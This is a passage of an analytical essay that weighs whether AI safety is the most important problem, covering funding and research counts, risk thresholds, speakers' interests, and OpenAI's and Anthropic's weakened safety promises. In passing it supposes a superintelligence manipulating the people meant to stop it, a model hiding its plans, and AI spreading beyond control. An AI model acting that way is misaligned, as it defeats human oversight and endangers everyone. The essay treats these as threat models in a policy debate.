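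Google searches followed a similar pattern in 2023, with interest in most of the best-known campaigners and organisations concerned with present harms holding steady or growing after extinction risk entered the news. One statistical estimate linked interest in existential risk with slightly fewer searches about copyright and slightly more for the Algorithmic Justice League, but it assumed that no hidden factor affected both interest in existential risk and these other searches. The League's funding also rose. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave it $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year as the foundation's 2021 grant.

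This evidence is suggestive but limited. Nobody knows what the Ford Foundation would have given if the open letter had never appeared, and funders can take more than a few months to change their minds. Swoboda and colleagues also include an employee of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. They concede that attention to existential risk could distract somewhat from other harms.

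Funding for AI safety more than tripled between 2025 and 2026. That growth doesn't show that the money was drawn away from work on other harms, because that depends on where it would otherwise have gone. Many of the large funders come from effective altruism, and without AI they might have paid for malaria nets or pandemic research. In that case, talk of extinction would be taking money from global health and hardly any from audits of biased software. Müller and Spielkamp cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had spent on AI safety, but this shows only that the field is well funded.

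They also point to Max Katz, a fellow whom an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This is decent evidence of access to legislators, but to show distraction, they would also need to find a bill on present harms that lost priority as a result.

The data on researchers are better. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) covers 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics (the field concerned with fairness, accountability and present harms) from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Based on their keywords, 2,874 were purely about safety and 2,959 purely about ethics, so safety had not crowded out ethics. Over 80% of collaborations stayed within one field. This suggests few established researchers move between the two,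 though it can't show which field new students would have chosen.

Some present harms do get very little research. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found ten on threats to people's thinking and mental health. Two were about addiction to AI, and none were about losing skills by relying on it. But the most popular safety topics were false information and discrimination, which are also present harms. Chalkidis and Søgaard blame the shortage of research on thinking and mental health on commercial incentives, regulation and researchers' preference for problems they can easily measure. They didn't count papers on loss of control, so they can't rule out that work on it draws attention from these harms, but their explanation doesn't depend on it.

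### How likely a catastrophe has to be

Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, answered *Nature*'s editors in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). The title is his name for the rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He compares this with an emergency room, where doctors check many patients who turn out to be fine, because missing a heart attack would be much worse than checking a healthy patient.

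Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. In 1986 engineers warned that cold weather could make its rubber seals fail. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle exploded with seven people on board. NASA's management had aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. Price wants a stricter standard for AI, because everyone's life might be at stake. As a crude upper limit, he suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, which is about one per 10 million flights. He concludes that people who want to set the risk aside face a very high burden of proof, and that *Nature*'s editors couldn't have had the expertise to meet it.

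Price is right that AI meets this threshold. Even the median superforecaster's estimate, a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100, is tens of thousands of times higher than one in 10 million. Someone who thinks that estimate is a hundred times too high should still want people to work on the problem.

But many dangers meet a threshold that low. A one-in-10-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths, far fewer than malaria causes in a week. A danger that only just passed Price's test would deserve somebody's attention, but it would rank far below the top global problems. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics also pass, and the test doesn't rank them against each other or against AI. Price's argument therefore supports calling AI safety "a priority", as the open letter did, but not "the most important" problem. That claim requires comparing how likely and how bad the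 dangers are, and how far extra work would reduce each one.

Richards and colleagues object that this kind of reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, in which the infinite harm of hell outweighs any doubt about whether God exists. They add that governments spend little on deflecting asteroids, which could also wipe out humanity. Price answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The asteroid comparison fits his rule quite well. Ord puts all natural existential risks this century at one in ten thousand, while the median AI researcher put the risk from AI at 5%, which is 500 times higher. A government could therefore spend a little on asteroids and much more on AI without being inconsistent.

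### Whether present harms should come first

Müller and Spielkamp object more fundamentally to this arithmetic because, on views that centre on rights, benefits elsewhere can't simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights. Spending money on preventing a catastrophe, for example, doesn't justify letting a biased system deny a family housing.

This argument seems right about what governments may do. An agency that uses such a system should stop, and it can do so without changing the budget for alignment. The argument helps less in deciding how to spend that budget, since the people an AI catastrophe would kill have rights too. Müller and Spielkamp's objection to counting endless future generations also doesn't apply to the simpler calculation that counts only people alive today.

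Lazar and colleagues' argument relies more on urgency, which depends on both when the danger arrives and how long a solution takes. Suppose dangerous AI is 20 years away and developing a reliable way to control it would take 15 years. Researchers who wait ten years before starting would finish five years too late. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) make this point in *AI Risk Skepticism* against people who think it is too early to worry.

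Perhaps the best reason to put present harms first, which Lazar and colleagues mention, is that people can study them and see whether a remedy works. This is an argument about solvability. It could favour work on present harms even if extinction is the larger problem, because nobody can yet measure how much alignment research lowers that risk.

Swoboda and colleagues also examine two arguments that present-day precautions would be enough. The first is that AI becomes dangerous only through human failings such as carelessness and malice, which society already has reasons to reduce, so it needn't spend much on studying an AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues reply that finding out which failings matter most may require studying a takeover.

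The other argument is that humanity will pass several checkpoints at which it can stop. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". Richards and colleagues add that AI depends on people for its chips and electricity, so even a superintelligent system would have reason to keep people alive until machines could run the whole economy. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later checkpoints would work, because a superintelligence could manipulate the people who are supposed to stop it. That leaves the decision whether to build a superintelligence. If that is the checkpoint that matters, governments need to pay attention before anyone reaches it, and the distraction objection more or less discourages this.

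### Work that helps with both, and work that doesn't

Some research reduces near and distant harms at once. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,555 papers and found that AI ethics and AI safety researchers both study how to teach AI systems human values and how to explain the systems' decisions. Both also use autoencoders, programs that help researchers pick out the concepts a model represents internally. Ethics researchers use them to look for bias, while safety researchers look for any concepts they can interpret. An auditor might use such a tool to check whether a bank's model considers race when judging loan applications, and a safety researcher might use a similar one to check whether a more powerful model is hiding its plans.

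Such overlap is less common than it could be. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 59 papers, under 2%, as seriously combining the two fields' concerns, and about 95% as not engaging substantially with the other field. None of the 59 dealt with making models robust against attack, compared with a fifth of the unengaged papers.

Reducing present harms might also make a later catastrophe less likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing systems could make other existential risks worse. Müller and Spielkamp suggest this could happen if human rights violations weaken democracy and leave countries unable to cooperate against larger threats. This is plausible, but they admit it needs empirical research. The argument also doesn't put present harms first, since preventing catastrophe is part of its reason for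 dealing with them.

In other cases the two aims conflict. Richards and colleagues give the example of limits on open-source releases, in which a developer publishes a model for anyone to download and run. Limits make sense if the worry is an AI system that spreads beyond anyone's control, but they also help the largest companies keep their hold on the market and make it harder for outsiders to examine models. A regulator has to decide which danger matters more. Swoboda and colleagues mention that the aims can also compete for effort, since removing bias and abuse from training data may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

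### What 2026 did to "a way off yet"

Many versions of the objection assumed that advanced AI was far off. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, contrasted AI's present risks with "a science fiction future". Lazar and colleagues thought that runaway AI would require a scientific advance nobody could anticipate. In July 2025 the Brookings commentary said there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. It also repeated a remark, attributed to the computer scientist Andrew Ng, comparing worry about existential risk to worry about overpopulation on Mars.

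The Brookings claim has held up worst. For their 2026 paper, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used an OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, to classify more than 3,500 papers. A second OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, read 163 of those papers and drew up the categories for a detailed analysis. Research assistants used to do this sort of work. The two researchers checked 272 of Luna's classifications, and at first their own answers matched Luna's only moderately well. They changed some of their answers after reading the reasons Luna gave.

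Superintelligence could still be 10 or 20 years away, as Irving accepts, but anyone who assumes it is remote now has to argue for that. The point about machines running the whole economy has held up better, because AI systems still need people to build their data centres and power stations. It is less reassuring about people misusing AI to make weapons, which Richards and colleagues always considered a real danger.

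Lazar and colleagues wrote in 2023 that if industry leaders believed their current or next systems might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. In September 2026 several chief executives called for a slowdown, a much smaller step. But if the danger is as close as some of them now think, its urgency is now a reason to work on it.

A newer version of the objection doesn't depend on timing. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) warns of "trajectory neglect", in which researchers underestimate harms that build up over time because they focus on vivid catastrophes, single answers and identifiable incidents. An AI companion might pass every test of its individual replies and still harm someone who talks to it daily for a year. The paper doesn't rank such harms above extinction, and it accepts that companions don't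 always change users for the worse, since some studies find that they briefly relieve loneliness. It calls for evidence about sustained use before anyone describes a system as safe for it. Researchers could collect this evidence by following users for months, without anyone having to stop working on alignment.

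## Whether the speakers' interests and conduct weaken the claim

Most of the organisations that rank AI safety at or near the top of the world's problems benefit when people believe them. Companies gain staff, investors and influence over the law, and institutes gain grants. Some of the companies have also dropped public safety promises, which is surprising if the people running them think everyone's life may be at stake.

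### What a superlative does for the speaker

OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence Inc. both made their claims while recruiting. Good machine-learning researchers are scarce, and some care about more than pay. In May 2024, Fortune reported that a reputation for safety was helping AI companies attract talent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many of Anthropic's recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why.

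Claiming to work on the most important problem can also attract money. Safe Superintelligence Inc. raised $1 billion in September 2024, less than three months after its launch, when it had about ten employees and no product. Investors were presumably also paying for the record of its co-founder Ilya Sutskever, so nobody can tell how much the claim contributed.

A warning can also work as an advertisement, because a company that says its technology might overpower humanity is telling investors that the technology will be extraordinarily powerful. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was boasting of a $30 trillion potential market while its chief executive called for a slowdown.

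Most industries play down the dangers of what they sell, since warnings bring lawsuits, regulation and nervous customers. AI companies that dismiss the danger have interests too. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) complained that the leaders of Mistral, a French AI company, play down the risks of the most advanced systems and sometimes dismiss them. Mistral publishes its models for anyone to download, which strict safety rules could restrict. Anyone who discounts Anthropic's warnings because of its interests should therefore treat Mistral's reassurances the same way.

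Critics also suspect regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves instead of the public. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $100 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $50 million would have to close. A law that slows every company equally could also keep the leading company ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture.

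Outsiders can test the accusation by looking at whom a proposed rule would burden. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that regulators try to spare smaller developers unnecessary compliance work. This counts against the simplest version of the accusation, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic has too much say. Karpf is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine, but he still doesn't want the industry to regulate itself.

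Superlatives are also common wherever people compete for attention. Christiaan Vinkers and colleagues found in 2015 that the share of biomedical abstracts containing positive words such as "novel" and "unprecedented" had risen from 2% in the late 1970s to 17.5% in 2014, with no similar rise in neutral words. Halvorson, Wong and Feeley (2024), in *Increasing Use of Promotional Language in Orthopaedic Surgery Abstracts*, searched 112,916 abstracts for 139 adjectives that can signal hype. They found at least one in 67% of abstracts from 1985 and 92.5% of those from 2020. Some of that rise may only reflect longer abstracts, and some of the discoveries really were novel, but orthopaedic research probably didn't improve enough to explain the rest.

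If scientists use stronger words when more papers compete for readers, a company competing for engineers is likely to do the same. "The most important technical problem of our time" is therefore weaker evidence than it would be from someone who rarely used such language, though the claim could still be true.

### How far to discount an interested speaker

Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe. A scientist with nothing to gain would warn you 80% of the time if the risk were serious and 10% if it weren't, so her warning should raise your estimate to 77%. A company that is hiring would give the same warning 90% of the time if the risk were serious and 70% if it weren't, so its warning should raise your estimate only to about 36%.

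These figures are invented, but they illustrate the effect of self-interest. It can make a speaker's warning nearly worthless as evidence of danger, but it doesn't turn the warning into evidence of safety, so your estimate never falls below 30%.

Speakers' interests are a reason to discount their testimony, but their arguments don't depend on testimony in the same way. A reader who doesn't trust OpenAI at all can still examine Leike and Sutskever's reasons for thinking that human supervision will fail. But the reader can't rely on the selection of arguments, since speakers with a stake in a claim tend to leave out whatever doesn't support it.

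Self-interest therefore weakens Safe Superintelligence Inc.'s claim the most, because the company offered almost no argument for it. It weakens 80,000 Hours' claim less, because the charity publishes its reasoning and sells no AI. But the charity's final ranking of problems relies on its staff's judgement, and since it focused its work on AI in 2025, changing its mind would be expensive and embarrassing. The Center for AI Safety's open letter relied heavily on who signed it. The chief executives' signatures deserve more skepticism than those of the academics, who had less to gain.

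### Suspicious convergence

Gregory Lewis, a doctor involved in effective altruism, imagined an opera lover called Oliver who argues that giving to the opera is the best way to support the arts. His friend Eleanor replies that she cares more about human welfare. Oliver then says that the opera is best for human welfare too. He could be right, but that would be quite a coincidence, and it is more likely that he says so because he loves opera. Lewis called this "suspicious convergence".

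If you rank ten projects by three unrelated standards, the chance that one project comes first on all three is one in a hundred. Standards usually overlap a bit, which raises that chance. Fast runners can generally throw further than slow ones, for instance. But the fastest sprinter is not the best javelin thrower, partly because elite athletes train for one event instead of others. Another reason is that many people are nearly as fast, and one of them will probably throw better.

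The founders of Safe Superintelligence Inc. also reached a conclusion that suited their interests. They decided that the most important technical problem of our time was one Sutskever already worked on, and that the right response was to start a company whose product would be enormously valuable. Amodei's account of Anthropic is similar. He thinks a careful company has more influence on its rivals if it leads the race, which is also good for business, though he admits that leading speeds up the whole field.

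Lewis acknowledged that such a coincidence is less surprising when some options are vastly better than the rest. If work on AI safety were a hundred times as effective as most alternatives, it could easily come first by several standards. But we can't expect someone who doubts that it is so effective to accept this defence.

A claim that AI safety is best for people alive today, future generations, animals and the economy would deserve much more suspicion than a claim that it is best under particular assumptions. 80,000 Hours mostly avoids this problem, because it tells readers who reject its views about the future that other causes should rank higher. Duffy's comparisons for Rethink Priorities also gave the untidy result you would expect from an honest attempt, since the winner changed with the weight given to hens.

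It also helps to know whether the belief or the job came first. The mathematician Tsimerman had no career in AI safety to defend when he took up the cause. Lewis suggested another sign of bias, which is changing your mind about something large without changing any of your plans. By that standard, a company that comes to believe the danger is near should behave differently.

None of this proves that a biased person is wrong. Lewis thought Eleanor should usually keep talking to Oliver, partly because she might be mistaken about his motives and partly because accusations of bias are easy to return. For example, a critic who has spent years campaigning on other harms of AI also has a cause to protect.

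### Warnings that cost the speaker something

People who give something up in order to speak are probably sincere. Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon, who gave up shares when he resigned in September 2026, said OpenAI and Anthropic cared more about beating their competitors than about safety.

In 2024, former OpenAI employees could lose a lot of money by speaking out. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the company made departing staff sign an agreement that let it take back shares they had already earned if they criticised it. Staff who refused to sign would also lose the shares. Altman said he had been unaware of the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company would fix it.

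Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost trust in its leaders to handle AGI responsibly. He later estimated that nearly half of the staff working on AGI safety had left, according to Fortune (2024). But some departures involved less sacrifice than they appear to. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, and Sutskever soon had a billion dollars in funding for his own company. Both may have been sincere, but their criticism of OpenAI, spoken or implied, also suited the companies they moved to.

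In July 2026, 1,134 people, nearly all of them employees of AI companies, signed an open letter asking the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development. A slowdown could reduce the value of their shares, and 267 of them withheld their names. The largest group, 533 people, worked at Anthropic, where signing can't have been very risky because Amodei signed too.

A person's sacrifice is evidence that they are sincere, but sincere people are often wrong. Resignations also give a skewed picture of opinion inside a company, because worried employees are the most likely to leave and contented ones rarely announce that they are staying. Agreements that penalize criticism have the opposite effect, because they discourage worried employees from speaking. And most of these people, like Coxon, were warning about how companies behave, which doesn't settle whether AI safety is more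 important than other problems.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI made an unusually specific promise to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. Compute means computing power, mostly on the specialised chips used to train and run AI. The alignment team needed those chips for its experiments, and everyone building products needed them too.

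Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. It got a much smaller share through the regular budget, which the company revised every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budgets, but according to these sources, OpenAI's leaders routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and other executives, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI responded to Kahn's requests for comment. *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, daily.dev's summary of a *New Yorker* investigation, puts the team's share at 1–2%.

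The promise was vague enough to make such disputes likely. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little at first and most in the fourth. On the loosest of these readings, OpenAI still had until 2027 to catch up. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would have shrunk as a share of the total as the company bought more chips.

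In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, as people might one day have to do. But one source said the shortage of chips held back its more ambitious ideas. Most of the sources thought the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. Sutskever never went back to work at the company, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to fight for its share of chips. Another source said the shortage had been there from the start.

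Sutskever and Leike both left in mid-May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded their team of about 25 and moved its members to other jobs. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* reports that he had long disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked him and agreed that the company had to keep improving its safety work. They wanted more emphasis on testing the models under development and less on theories about controlling future ones.

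That is a defensible view of how to do safety research, and many people in the field share it. But OpenAI had promised something different, and ten months after the announcement it no longer had a team devoted to aligning superintelligence.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. On 24 February 2026, it replaced the policy with one that keeps this commitment only if its competitors meet certain conditions.

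Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its capability levels had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. The US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that found nobody could currently protect a model against the most capable state hackers.

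Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. It will hold back a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, until it loses its lead or can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also hold back if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards and its own are worse. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is when people worried about AI would most want somebody to slow down. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the conditions apply, and it admits that it will often lack the information to be sure.

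Critics disagree about what the change reveals. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, thinks Anthropic has dropped a "veneer of safety" that it used for marketing. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also criticises the retreat from firm commitments but appreciates the honesty. He thinks withdrawing a promise openly shows more integrity than quietly breaking it later.

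I think most readers would agree that Mowshowitz is right about integrity, but withdrawing a promise openly doesn't help anyone who relied on it. Anthropic rewrote the policy before reaching the levels where it expected the promise to become hard to keep. A promise to pause matters only at those levels, so the 2023 version turned out to be weak evidence of what the company would do under pressure.

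### Staff, grades and the November statement

In March 2026, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff at four AI companies, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI had about 200, while xAI had two or three. OpenAI reportedly planned to nearly double its workforce that year. If it did so without adding safety staff, their share of its workforce would fall by almost half.

The count is a rough outside estimate that depends on who is classed as safety staff. An engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests could be classed either way. Nobody knows what the right share would be, and 200 people with plenty of computing power could achieve more than 500 without it. Still, 3.4% is hard to reconcile with the claim that safety is the company's most important technical problem, and more consistent with safety being one serious problem among many.

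The Future of Life Institute's index assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause. They gave no company more than a C− for existential safety, which covers preparations to prevent a catastrophe such as losing control of AI. They concluded that the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were more reassuring in public than their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation justified.

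Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) gives reasons for caution about these grades. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk, and several of its seven reviewers share its concerns. Only five of the nine companies completed its survey, so the reviewers relied largely on public documents. Mistral objected that the method penalises open models. These criticisms of the grades are fair, but the weakened promises are easier to check because the companies published both the old and new versions.

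In November, Amodei called for a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and slower development of frontier AI. Anthropic had already begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were received coldly outside the company.

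On 18 November, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, its critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, using its safety reputation to attract investors and staff, and lobbying for rules that serve its own interests. They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes the center as joining "a rare coalition", although the statement's contact addresses belong to the center.

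*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists Nobel and Turing prize winners as signatories alongside Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who wants AI development to go faster. Irving, who gives even odds that AI will kill everyone, signed, and so did Steven Pinker, who has long considered such fears exaggerated. The signatories disagree about how dangerous AI is, but they share a low opinion of Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that by late November Anthropic was a trillion-dollar company losing allies in the safety movement.

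Some signatories have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which hosts open models. The statement is also not fully independent of the index, because Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger, one of the index's reviewers, both signed the statement. Readers who discount Amodei's word for self-interest should discount the statement too. But they don't need to trust the signatories to judge the accusation that Anthropic weakened its promises, because anyone can compare the policies.

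### The case for a careful developer

One of the companies' two main replies comes from Amodei, who argues that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI, so a careful developer at the frontier can make everyone safer. It can publish safety methods for others to copy, and compete for staff in a way that pushes rivals to behave better. He calls this a "Race to the Top". If it works, Anthropic makes the overall risk lower than it would be if the company had never existed.

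Some evidence supports this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first, and GovAI agrees that such policies became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But companies can copy weaker commitments as well as stronger ones, and by June 2026 four of them had weakened their promises to pause.

The argument also depends on Anthropic being much more careful than whoever would take its place. The index ranked Anthropic first overall with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. If those grades are roughly right, the difference is small, and it has to outweigh whatever Anthropic adds to the speed of the race. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger.

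The other reply is that one company can't slow a race alone. If Anthropic paused while less careful companies carried on, those companies would determine how fast AI advances, and Anthropic would lose its influence and its ability to study the most advanced models. Semafor quoted an executive who told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Suppose two companies would each prefer that both pause, but each would rather keep going than pause alone. If each promises to pause only when the other does, both can keep going without breaking their promises. Getting them both to pause takes something more, such as a law or a treaty with inspections. So it is consistent for Amodei to drop a unilateral promise and ask Congress for rules that bind everyone.

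But this reply explains only why a company might not pause, not why OpenAI refused its alignment team chips it had promised. OpenAI could have kept that promise whatever its competitors did, though its products would have suffered somewhat. Every company in a race, including a careless one, can make the same excuse, so an outsider learns more from whether a company supports a specific law that would hurt its own interests.

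If the companies are right, AI safety is just as important, but the most valuable work on it might be outside the companies. When competition keeps every developer from using the safety methods it already has, another alignment researcher may achieve less than another person working on laws, inspections or an international agreement.

### What a broken promise is evidence of

People within a company can disagree about safety. Leike and Sutskever wrote that alignment was vital and fought for computing power, and they may have meant every word even though other executives refused it. A company may also break a promise because it was too optimistic, faced competition or changed leaders. A broken promise therefore makes it less likely that the company was sincere, but rarely settles the question.

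OpenAI's broken promises are much stronger evidence about its work than about the claim that AI safety is the most important problem. An engineer who joined its alignment team in 2023 because of the promised chips relied on false information. Even if alignment was the most important technical problem and one more researcher could have helped, OpenAI turned out to be a poor place to work on it. Donors and applicants should therefore give a lot of weight to the record of broken promises when choosing between organisations.

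AI companies' broken safety promises are very little evidence against the danger of AI, and may be evidence for it. If a builder leaves out the fire doors he promised, that doesn't show that fires are harmless. It makes the building more dangerous, and someone else now needs to install the doors. Likewise, if AI companies spend less on safety than they claim, the risk is probably higher and independent safety work is more neglected than it looked.

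People inside AI companies know more about the technology than outsiders do, so it would count against the claim if they privately thought the danger was small. But behaving as though it were small is only weak evidence that they think so. An executive who believes there is a 10% chance of catastrophe might still race, just as someone who thinks the chance is zero would, if he expects his rivals to build the same system anyway and would rather own it himself.

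### Signs of belief that outsiders can check

Some conduct distinguishes sincere speakers from those who only want staff or investors, because insincere speakers would lose a lot by acting that way.

| Sign | What to check | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the budget | How much computing power, money and staff goes to safety, under a published definition | OpenAI promised a share without defining it, and Olson had to estimate staff numbers from outside |
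| Costly commitments | Whether the organisation keeps a promise once it costs time or money | OpenAI didn't deliver the promised chips, according to Kahn's sources; Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause |
| Conditions for changing course | Which published events or findings would make it stop, slow down or rank something else first | Anthropic names two situations in which it will delay; 80,000 Hours explains which views would lower AI's rank |
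| Outside scrutiny | Whether independent people can see internal evidence and publish what they conclude | Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and promises outside reviews of some risk reports |
| Freedom to criticise | Whether staff can leave and speak without losing their shares | OpenAI's agreements in 2024 threatened those shares; Anthropic's policy rules out contracts that stop staff raising safety concerns |

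How a company divides its computing power is probably the best measure of its priorities, because every team wants more and managers have to refuse somebody. Counting published papers overstates safety's share of the work, because companies publish much of their safety research and keep most of their work on language models' capabilities secret. A company could also inflate its safety budget by relabeling ordinary product testing as safety. An independent auditor would need to see the accounts and agree beforehand on what counts as safety.

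Conditions for changing course are easy to publish, but they reveal more if they are specific. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise would be more useful if he specified which test results would convince him and named someone outside the company who could judge whether they had occurred.
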